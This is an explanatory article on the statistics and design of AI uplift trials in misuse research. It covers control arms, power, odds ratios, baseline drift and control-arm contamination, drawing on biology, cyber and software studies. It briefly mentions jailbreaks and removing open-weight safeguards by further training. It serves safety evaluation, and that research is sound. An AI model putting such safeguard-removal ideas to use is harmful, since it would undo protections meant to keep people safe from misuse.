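# Control conditions, sample sizes and statistical power in AI uplift experiments

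## What is an AI uplift experiment, and how is its result expressed?

An AI uplift experiment measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system, withhold it from the others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. They have run such trials with programmers, lawyers and students. In research on misuse, the tasks stand in for steps towards a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

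Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison. A figure for uplift has no definite meaning without that comparison, because a chatbot may help a novice a great deal compared with a textbook and hardly at all compared with last year's chatbot. The change can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial).

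Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that organisations' definitions of "uplift" contradict one another. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to the gain of one model version over another, with no human performance involved. Anthropic uses the word in two senses in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model). It describes uplift trials with control arms, and also an "uplift" score from 0 to 4 that experts gave the model after working with it. Such a score may be a good estimate, but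 it is not an experimental result, because nobody measured the difference it estimates.

Safety decisions depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that posed by the resources people already have. An uplift trial measures one component of marginal risk, the change in people's success at a task that stands in for the harmful one when they have access to the model.

### Why benchmarks do not answer the question

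A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model completes alone. By early 2025, according to the independent evaluator METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result does not measure how well a person could use the model, which requires knowing what to ask, noticing when an answer is wrong and then doing the work by hand. It also does not compare the model with other resources. If a search engine and instructional videos would have taken the same user just as far, the model adds nothing to what that user can do, however high its score.

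The largest public laboratory trial so far shows how wide the gap can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through harmless tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the web. Of these, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the web alone. On one task the models often supplied wrong information, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmarks still have some value, and the trial may also be biased. METR points out that participants who are slow to learn how to use a model will make it look weaker than it would with experienced users.

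Developers, governments and independent groups all carry out uplift trials. Developers' own trials are often small. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 biologists using the new model with 10 using an earlier one and 6 using only the internet. Anthropic does not run trials for every model, and in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 it reserves the right to skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Governments run trials or commission them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and AISI paid for the 157-person hacking trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. An independent group, Active Site, ran the 153-person trial with money from charities and from the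 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

### The parts of a trial

The explanations below use an invented example in which 100 novices have a day to write a workable plan for some harmless laboratory procedure. Fifty of them, the AI arm, may use a chatbot and the web. The other fifty, the control arm, may use only the web, which is called an internet-only control. Ten people succeed in the control arm and fifteen in the AI arm. The sample size is realistic, since the median was 110 participants across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them.

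Those five extra successes can be credited to the chatbot because chance alone decided who got it. Had the novices chosen for themselves, the more motivated ones might have taken the chatbot, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment balances such differences between the arms on average, including differences nobody thought to measure. In any single draw, the abler people may still land mostly in one arm, and the statistics below account for this. In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician made the draw from a public source of random numbers, at times the team had registered beforehand, so that nobody could repeat it to get a result they preferred.

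Graders then judge the plans. A grader who knows which plans came from the AI arm may unintentionally mark them up or down, so in blinded grading the grader sees a code instead of a name and an arm. Participants cannot be blinded, because they can see whether they have a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had two couriers collect the laboratory samples and mix them across arms before anyone assessed them, and also blinded the statisticians.

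Researchers can also fool themselves after the data are in, because with several tasks, scoring methods and statistical tests to choose from, some combination will usually look impressive. Pre-registration means filing the plan with a public registry before the results are known. The plan names a primary outcome, the main result by which the trial will be judged. For Active Site, it was completion of the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues changed their statistical test because so few people succeeded, and they lowered the pass mark for one task after the study had ended. They made both changes before they learned who had been in which arm, and they reported both, so readers can judge them.

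The last choice is how to count people who drop out. Suppose that ten of the forty control participants who failed had gone home at lunchtime, while nobody in the AI arm did. If the researchers count only those who stayed, the control arm's success rate rises from 10 in 50 to 10 in 40, or 25%, and the apparent uplift shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, although nobody's performance has changed. In another trial, excluding dropouts could inflate the uplift. Counting everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards, keeps the groups comparable. This is called intention-to-treat analysis, and Kelly and colleagues recommend it as the main analysis. An analysis of completers covers only people who stick to the programme, and it loses some of the protection that randomisation gave against differences between the groups.

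The choice of whom to include in the analysis can determine whether a result is statistically significant. On Active Site's cell-culture task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the AI arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the control arm, with a p value (explained below) of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p value was 0.025. Only the second result is significant by the usual cut-off of 0.05.

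### Three ways to compare the same two rates

In the invented trial, 20% of the control arm succeeds, which is called the base rate, and 30% of the AI arm succeeds. There are three common ways to combine these two rates into a single figure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points | −7 to +27 points |
| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3.0 |
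| Odds ratio | (15 ÷ 35) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.3 |

"Risk" is a medical term that here means only the chance of success. The risk difference is the number of extra successes per 100 people, so in this case about ten more of every 100 novices succeed with the chatbot than would have without it. The risk ratio is a multiplier, and it doesn't show how common success was without the chatbot. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 people. Aguirre and colleagues give their main results as differences, for instance 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest of their hacking tasks. For most purposes, it is best to report the success rate in both arms, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

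The odds ratio is easy to misreport. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the control arm's odds are 10 to 40, or 0.25, and the AI arm's are 15 to 35, or about 0.43. Dividing the AI arm's odds by the control arm's gives an odds ratio of 1.7. The people with the chatbot were 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so it is wrong to report the result as "1.7 times more likely to succeed". The difference between the two ratios is small here and grows as success becomes common. With success rates of 60% and 80%, the odds ratio is 2.7 and the risk ratio is only 1.3.

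Researchers still have reasonable grounds for using odds ratios. The standard regression models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them, and a single odds ratio can apply at any base rate, whereas a success rate of 60% cannot double. But odds ratios are sometimes described as if they were ratios of probabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology questions answered at a computer, describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times. Hong and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe an odds ratio as "how much more likely" a participant was to reach a later step.

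Odds ratios are sometimes misreported as ratios of probabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using AI as for a group with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". How accurate that is depends on the internet group's success rate, which AISI's sentence does not give. If 5% of that group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies about 20% with AI, a fourfold rise. If half succeeded, it implies 82% with AI, or about 1.6 times the internet group's rate.

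### Allowing for luck

Ten percentage points is what happened to these 100 people. Another draw of 100 would have given another number, and the confidence interval is a measure of how much such numbers wander. For the risk difference the usual approximation takes each arm's success rate times its failure rate, divides by the number of people in the arm, adds the two results and takes the square root:

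√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.086

This is the standard error, the typical amount by which the estimate would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 10 points gives an interval from −7 to +27. The data are reasonably compatible with a chatbot that somewhat lowers the success rate, has no effect on it, or more than doubles it. Values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than values near the ends.

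If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that the interval from this particular trial has a 95% chance of containing it. That kind of statement requires a credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, an explicit assumption about which effects were plausible beforehand. Neither kind of interval accounts for a biased grader or a badly chosen task.

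The p value is calculated by assuming that the chatbot makes no difference to anyone. The same 25 people would then have succeeded in either arm, and only random assignment put 15 of them in one arm and 10 in the other. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that random assignment would split them at least that unevenly, in either direction, which is 36% (p = 0.36). A one-sided test, which counts only splits in the AI arm's favour, gives 0.18. Hong and colleagues used the one-sided test, having said in advance that they would look only for improvement.

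So the p value means only that a split like this one would be unremarkable if the chatbot were useless. It does not mean there is a 36% probability that the chatbot is useless, and it is not evidence of uselessness, since the interval extends to 27 points. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Kelly and colleagues prefer to treat p as a continuous measure, always reported with an effect size and its interval, and would ask for p below 0.005 for new claims about what AI does.

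Two mistakes are possible with either kind of cut-off. A false positive is a significant result when the AI system makes no difference. The 0.05 rule limits these to about 5 in 100 trials of systems that make no difference. A false negative is a non-significant result when the system does help. In misuse research, a false positive may lead to unnecessary restrictions, while a false negative may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

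Statistical power is the probability that a trial avoids a false negative when the true effect is a stated size. Suppose the chatbot's true effect is to raise success from 20% to 30%, as observed. A trial with 50 people in each arm would reach significance only about one time in five, even with a test somewhat more lenient than Fisher's. The other four in five trials would be false negatives, even though the chatbot makes novices 50% more likely to succeed.

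## What should people with AI access be compared with?

The control arm in the invented trial had the web, but the researchers could have given it less or more. Suppose that 25% of novices succeed at a task when they have the web and a new model without safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). The table compares that 25% with invented success rates for five possible control arms.

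| What the control arm has | Control arm's success rate | Uplift from the new model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | +23 points | What the web and the model together add to memory |
| The web | 10% | +15 points | What the model adds to the web |
| The web and the previous model | 19% | +6 points | What the new release adds to the previous one |
| The web and a human expert | 40% | −15 points | How far the model falls short of an expert |
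| The web and the new model with safeguards on | 13% | +12 points | How much help the safeguards prevent |

Every figure in the third column is a correct measurement of the same model, so a developer and its critics could each accurately quote a different one.

### What each control is good for

If the control arm works from memory, the trial measures what people gain from having any help at all. A university might want that figure before allowing chatbots in a closed-book exam. For misuse research it is nearly useless, since anyone planning an attack would use a search engine. Eight of the 23 points in the table come from the web, so attributing all 23 to the model overstates its effect.

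A trial can make the same mistake less visibly when its arms differ in something besides the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, in which both arms had the internet and only one had OpenAI's o1. If the AI arm had not had the web, the trial would have tested the chatbot as a substitute for web search rather than an addition to it. Even when the AI arm has both, the comparison can shift in that direction, because people with a chatbot may neglect the web. Researchers who run such trials raised this concern with McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who report it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. If only the AI arm gets a course in using chatbots, the course may also teach it some biology, so it is safer to give both arms the course.

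The internet-only control is common in misuse research. It measures what AI adds to what people could do before chatbots, and it is useful for decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether models of this kind need safeguards at all. Risk modellers need the same comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate each step of an attack for a world without language models, and then estimate what the models add.

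 A trial with an older-model control cannot supply that addition, because its control arm already has AI.

People misread results from this control when they attribute the whole difference between the arms to one model release. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants in the AI arm had access to several models, so the difference reflects access to the whole set. If the researchers had removed one model, participants could have used the others and might have done nearly as well.

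The web has also changed. Some researchers define the control as "2023 level online resources", but McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now include AI and that AI writes a growing share of the content they return. Leaving these in place gives the control arm some AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. Blocking whole sites and search engines may leave the control arm with less than anybody had in 2023, which would inflate the measured uplift. Participants have changed too. Someone who has used chatbots for years may be worse at searching than a novice was in 2023, and filtering the web will not correct for that.

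Giving the control group an older model lets researchers measure what a release changes for people who already use AI. A developer needs that figure to decide whether it can release a new model with the previous one's safeguards. A small difference doesn't establish that the risk is small, because the previous model may already have been dangerous. The result also depends on which model the control group gets. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a company's own earlier model from a competitor's. A new model could help people much more than the company's earlier model does, but no more than a competitor's.

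The older model also has to match the new one in everything except capability. If the new model has no safeguards and the old one refuses half the requests, the new one will look more helpful even if it is worse at biology. And the older model has to stay the same throughout the trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw refusals increase in what was nominally the same model, and could no longer get the earlier version.

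Some studies give the control arm access to a human expert. This shows whether a model can replace a knowledgeable colleague, which matters if a developer has defined its safety threshold in those terms. For instance, on the 0-to-4 uplift scale that Anthropic gives its expert testers, a 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

When the control group can consult an expert, a true difference of zero would be alarming, because anyone with the model would then have the equivalent of an expert at hand. A non-significant result from a small trial would not establish that the difference is zero. The −15 points in the table do not show that the model is of little help to would-be attackers, because most of them have no virologist to consult and would otherwise use the web or another model. If one expert serves the whole control arm, the trial compares the model only with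 that person.

In the last row of the table, both arms have the new model and only the safeguards differ. The 12-point difference measures how much help the safeguards prevent, which is relevant to whether the safeguards are good enough for release. To learn what risk remains, researchers must compare the safeguarded model with the web, in this example 13% against 10%. They would need nearly 1,800 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference.

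A developer who runs only that comparison, with a few dozen people, will probably find nothing and may conclude that the model lacks the capability. The 25% shows that the capability is there, and an attacker with months to spare may find a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state whether the AI arm's model had its safeguards on. The survey of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 Anthropic trial that used models with and without safeguards. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial found no significant uplift, but it had only 30 experts in three arms, about ten per arm, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

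### Controls and baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control from a baseline. A control is the comparison group inside a trial, whereas a baseline is a reference point that readers use to put the result in context or to compare it with results from other trials and years. The web-only arm of the invented trial is a control, while "what a novice could do in 2023" is a baseline. The two may be the same at the time of the trial but differ later. A 15-point gain over the web-only arm remains true of that trial, but a reader some years later would be wrong to treat it as the gap between the newest model and what people ordinarily use, because by then people ordinarily use AI.

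One interviewee said that a control is always relative to some technology, and gave GitHub Copilot as an example. Programmers had editors that completed their lines before they had this AI assistant, so an estimate of what Copilot adds depends on whether the control arm may use those editors. Another interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point rises gradually and people can miss a large change in absolute capability. But a comparison with an old reference point may no longer match any situation that people are in.

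The interviewees suggest that researchers describe the technology or way of working that AI displaces, and choose a control that fits the decision at stake. Where feasible, researchers would use standard bundles of controls and baselines for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. A bundle for misuse trials might fix the search engines and sites that the control arm may use, the exact version of an older model, and the hours and pay. If two trials used the same bundle, differences in the controls could not explain a gap between their results. Safety thresholds also need a specified baseline because, as Kelly and colleagues note, many refer to increasing human capabilities without saying whether those humans already have AI.

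### How small steps can hide a large change

Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the web, and 14%, 19% and 25% succeed with three successive models. The developer tests the first model against the web and each later model against its predecessor, with 100 new people per arm each time. The figures below assume a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Comparison | True success rates | People per arm for 80% power | Power with 100 per arm |
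|---|---|---|---|
| Web and first model | 10% and 14% | about 1,035 | 14% |
| First and second model | 14% and 19% | about 865 | 16% |
| Second and third model | 19% and 25% | about 750 | 17% |
| Web and third model | 10% and 25% | about 100 | 80% |

The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between groups, so a difference two and a half times smaller takes about six times as many people. The increase is somewhat larger here because success rates nearer to 50% vary more by chance. With 100 people per arm, there is about a 60% chance that none of the three step-by-step trials will produce a significant result. The developer could then truthfully report three times in a row that it found no significant uplift over the previous model, even though the share of novices who succeed rose from one in ten to one in four.

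If each trial's estimate exactly equaled the true difference, adding up the three estimates would still not give a statistically significant result. The sum would be 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +33, because the chance errors of the three trials accumulate. A single trial of the third model against the web would give the same 15 points with an interval from 5 to 25, and it would need 200 people instead of 600.

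The calculation also assumes that nothing else changed between the trials. When Anthropic set biologists a protocol-writing task, those with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, against 5.6 for those with the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days to complete the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four, and Anthropic cautions that the conditions may explain some of the differences.

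Larger trials would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the developer sets its smallest effect of concern, the least uplift that would change its safety decision, at 10 points. With thousands of people per arm, it would measure the successive increases of 4, 5 and 6 points precisely, find each below 10, and release all three models without ever considering the total increase of 15. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", and no amount of statistical power can prevent it while every trial uses the previous model as its baseline.

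### The total contribution or the latest step?

The case for an older-model control is that a developer cannot undo other companies' releases, so the effect of releasing its new model is the difference between a world with that model and a world without it. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, strict safeguards on the new one will burden legitimate users and stop few attacks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed at a past date could handicap developers whose competitors are less careful, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

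An internet-only control is also becoming less realistic, because fewer and fewer people work with the web but without AI, and no single developer's decision would reverse that. A trial with this control measures how much AI has changed people's performance since about 2023. That is useful to know, but it is a poor guide to whether next month's release adds risk.

An older-model control makes past risk the baseline, even though often nobody has judged that risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues cite a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule makes sense where people have accepted the existing level of danger, but much less sense for a technology whose earlier versions were released after a comparison with still earlier ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading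 a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They also think a second dangerous model may add to the risk from the first. Some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker together than either alone. An uplift trial that gives each arm one model will not detect the effect of combining them. A company may also misjudge its competitor, since published test results can be incomplete or exaggerated and companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

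Developers use different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including downloadable models, and Meta asked whether a model made outcomes possible that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) found that developers did not consistently specify whether their baseline included modern AI. They warn that when it does, as in the drift example, each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with traditional risk management, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, before and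 after safeguards, and so does not depend on what a rival has released.

The two controls suit different decisions, and much of the dispute comes from using one figure for both. The internet-only control is the better guide to whether a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, because that depends on the total uplift. The other control is the better guide to how much a particular release adds once those safeguards are in place. Anthropic's 2025 framework came close to this division. It used the 2023 baseline to judge whether a capability needed safeguards, and competitors' behaviour counted only in reconsidering which safeguards to require.

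### Open-weight models change the comparison

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, so the help the model gives attackers today can still be reduced. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can withdraw such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards by further training. For misuse research, the most defensible older-model control is therefore the best open-weight model already available, with its safeguards off.

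The result depends on which open-weight model is best on the day of the trial. In the drift example, suppose the best open-weight model performs like the first of the three, at 14%. The new model, at 25%, then has an uplift of 11 points over it, which is above the 10-point threshold. If another company publishes the weights of a model that performs like the second, at 19%, the new model's uplift falls to 6 points. The new model now passes, even though it hasn't changed and the world has become more dangerous.

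When a developer publishes a model's weights, that model will become everyone else's control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other available models as one way to assess a release, but not as the only test. It calls making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one a slippery slope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the same "boiling frog" worry about open-weight releases.

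A trial at release is also less informative for an open-weight model than for one kept on a company's servers, because outsiders can keep improving the open-weight model for years. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and, for open models, also over the next 12 to 24 months.

Tse and colleagues observe that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they see the risk of misuse at the frontier concentrated among well-resourced actors. If researchers set up such a model, strip its safeguards and give it to novices through an easy-to-use chat window, the control arm may have something that few novices could get for themselves. That would make the new model's uplift look too small. This concern weakens once somebody else has modified the model, because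 the modified copy can spread as easily as the original. Researchers should therefore give the control arm a model that people like the participants could obtain, in the form available to them.

### A trial with three arms

A trial can measure both the new model's total uplift over the web and its step up from an older model if it randomly assigns people to three arms: the web, the web with the older model, and the web with the new model. The best design for a release decision would use an open-weight model as the older one and keep the safeguards off in both AI arms. Researchers can store an open-weight model and reuse the identical copy in their next trial, which they cannot count on with a commercial model. If the web arm's success rate moves from 10% to 18% between trials, the task, the participants or the web itself has changed, and researchers should not compare the two trials as if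 only the model were new.

The number of participants needed depends mainly on how far the older model is behind the new one. These figures assume the success rates in the drift example and don't correct for testing two comparisons. If the control is the immediate predecessor, with a 19% success rate, the two AI arms need about 750 people each. Adding a web arm of 100 people would make the trial only 7% larger and give it about a 97% chance of detecting the total difference between the new model and the web. If the control is the open-weight model, with a 14% success rate, about 200 people in each AI arm and 100 in the web arm would give 80% power to detect the difference between the two models and about 90% power to detect the total difference.

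Active Site's laboratory trial cost roughly $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the 1,600-person trial would cost about $20 million and the 500-person trial about $6 million. A trial using a computer task would cost much less, and some laboratory costs don't grow with the number of participants. Anthropic's 28-person trial of Claude Mythos Preview had three such arms. It reported a significant difference between the Mythos Preview arm and the web arm. The Mythos Preview arm also had a better average than the older-model arm, but the trial didn't report that difference as significant.

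If researchers can afford only 200 participants, they should drop the older model and keep the web arm. They would have an 80% chance of detecting the total uplift over web access. If they tested against the immediate predecessor instead, they would miss a real 6-point increase about five times in six.

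## What happens when the two groups do not differ in AI use as planned?

Participants choose whether to use a chatbot, whichever group they are randomly assigned to. In the invented trial of 100 novices, some of the 50 people in the AI arm may ignore the chatbot and search the web as usual, and some of the 50 in the control arm may use a chatbot on their phones. Researchers call AI use in the control arm contamination. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects much more contamination in uplift trials than in drug trials, where the control arm probably cannot get the drug.

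If some control participants use AI, or some treatment participants don't, the two arms become more alike and the trial understates the AI's effect. Medical researchers can often accept this error because it only makes a new drug look less effective than it is, but in misuse research it makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

### How much of the effect survives

Suppose that using the chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 20% to 30%, a true effect of 10 points. In the AI arm 90% of people use it, and in the control arm 20% use one against the rules. The AI arm's expected success rate is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%, and the control arm's is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. The trial will find about 7 points, because only 70% of the planned contrast is left. In general:

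observed difference = (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm) × true effect

| AI arm using AI | Control arm using AI | Contrast left | Observed difference if the true effect is 10 points | Sample needed, compared with full contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10 points | 1 × |
| 90% | 5% | 85% | 8.5 points | 1.4 × |
| 90% | 20% | 70% | 7 points | 2 × |
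| 70% | 30% | 40% | 4 points | 6 × |

The last column is 1 divided by the square of the contrast, so a contrast of 70% gives 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2. Researchers need about 290 people per arm to detect the full 10 points with 80% power, and about 605 per arm to detect the diluted 7 points. If they do not foresee the contamination and recruit 290 per arm, their chance of a significant result falls from 80% to about 50%.

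Researchers who know what share of each arm used AI can divide the 7 points by 0.7, the difference between the two shares. This gives the complier-average causal effect, which is the effect on people who use AI if assigned to the AI arm and don't use it if assigned to the control arm. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting it as a check beside the intention-to-treat result. The division does not restore the lost power, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it raises the estimate. It also depends on measuring both shares accurately. If 20% of the control arm used AI but only 5% admit it, the corrected figure is 8.2 points instead of 10.

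Excluding control participants who used AI, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees propose, can bias the estimate because those participants are not a random subset of the group. Suppose the ten who used AI were the most determined of the fifty controls, and five of them would have succeeded without it. Only five of the remaining forty succeed, or 12.5%, and the apparent uplift rises to 16.5 percentage points. If the ten instead turned to a chatbot because they had no chance of succeeding alone, the remaining forty include all ten people who would succeed without AI, and the apparent uplift falls to 4 points. Exclusion is harmless only when it removes few people, as in the Active Site trial, where 4 of 76 controls admitted occasional AI use and excluding them changed no conclusion.

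### Keeping AI out of the control arm

The simplest remedy is to block AI services on the network and supply the devices, as Hong and colleagues did. Blocking covers only the services on the block list, and only while participants are in the building. It works for a one-day task in a supervised room, but a trial that lets people work from home, as an attacker would, loses most of this protection.

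The AI built into search engines is harder to keep out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* told control participants to search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summary. Anyone who forgot got some help from a language model. This contamination doesn't fit the formula neatly, because it gives a small dose to many people instead of a full dose to a few. If the chatbot raises scores by 10 points and summaries raise everyone's score in the control arm by 2, the measured uplift is 8 points. A survey may miss this contamination altogether, because people who read a summary above their search results may not think they used AI.

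Usage logs can also miss AI use. In the same study, the platform recorded every call made through it to a language model, but the researchers could not rule out use outside it. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. That is reasonable, but the lack of a bonus also gave them less reason to try hard, as a real attacker would. Paying participants for success makes their motivation more realistic but also gives them more reason to cheat.

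Some researchers offer an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. This takes very little effort and gives an estimate of the share of the control arm that used AI, which the formula needs. The estimate depends on participants' honesty and memory, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. Researchers also have to keep the arms apart, with separate rooms or schedules, because a control participant who hears what the chatbot advised has received some of the treatment.

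### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks. This compares programmers with themselves, so a difference in ability between two groups cannot explain the result. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

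The researchers checked AI use with screen recordings. Programmers prompted no model in about 16% of the 44 usable recordings they labelled from tasks with AI allowed. In the 54 from tasks without AI, the researchers found three cases of AI use, at least one of which appeared accidental. The rate of AI use therefore differed by roughly 78 percentage points between the two conditions. Dilution cannot explain the surprising slowdown, because it shrinks an effect towards zero but does not reverse it. Correcting for dilution would increase the estimated slowdown to about 25%. Even in this study, the control condition was not entirely free of AI, because programmers could still use search engines.

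METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI and that it was changing the design (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

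METR thinks both figures probably understate the speedup because some developers and tasks never entered the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

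For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to half an hour each, so it saves 37.5% of the time across all ten. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of 21%. The dilution formula can't correct this because it requires the share of people or tasks that departed from the plan, and the withheld tasks were never in the data.

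The returning developers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster with AI is weak evidence of how much the tools improved, because the pay also changed, only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and the tasks they chose to submit may have been different. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task took. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this partly on conversations with them, and its first trial showed how wrong developers' impressions can be.

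Each of the alternatives METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade people to do without AI for a while. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Randomising whole developers, so that each works either always with AI or always without it, would make them less likely to withhold tasks, but it would deter more of them from taking part and give less statistical power. METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which needs an AI-free control.

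Misuse trials are partly protected from selection bias because the researchers set the tasks, so participants can't choose which ones to leave out. But recruitment and dropout can still bias the results. As more people routinely use AI to look things up, those who agree to spend weeks without it will be less and less typical, and those who quit after being assigned to the control arm may be the ones who rely on AI most.

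### When the AI arm gets less than the model can give

In the AI arm, a participant who never opens the chatbot lowers the share of users in the formula. One who uses it badly still counts as a user but lowers the effect itself. An employee of an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Counting messages does not measure skill either. In the Active Site trial, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and heavier users did no better at cell culture.

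*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested both novices with access to models and the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%, so the novices would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Most of them tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so combining human and AI work may not explain the whole difference.

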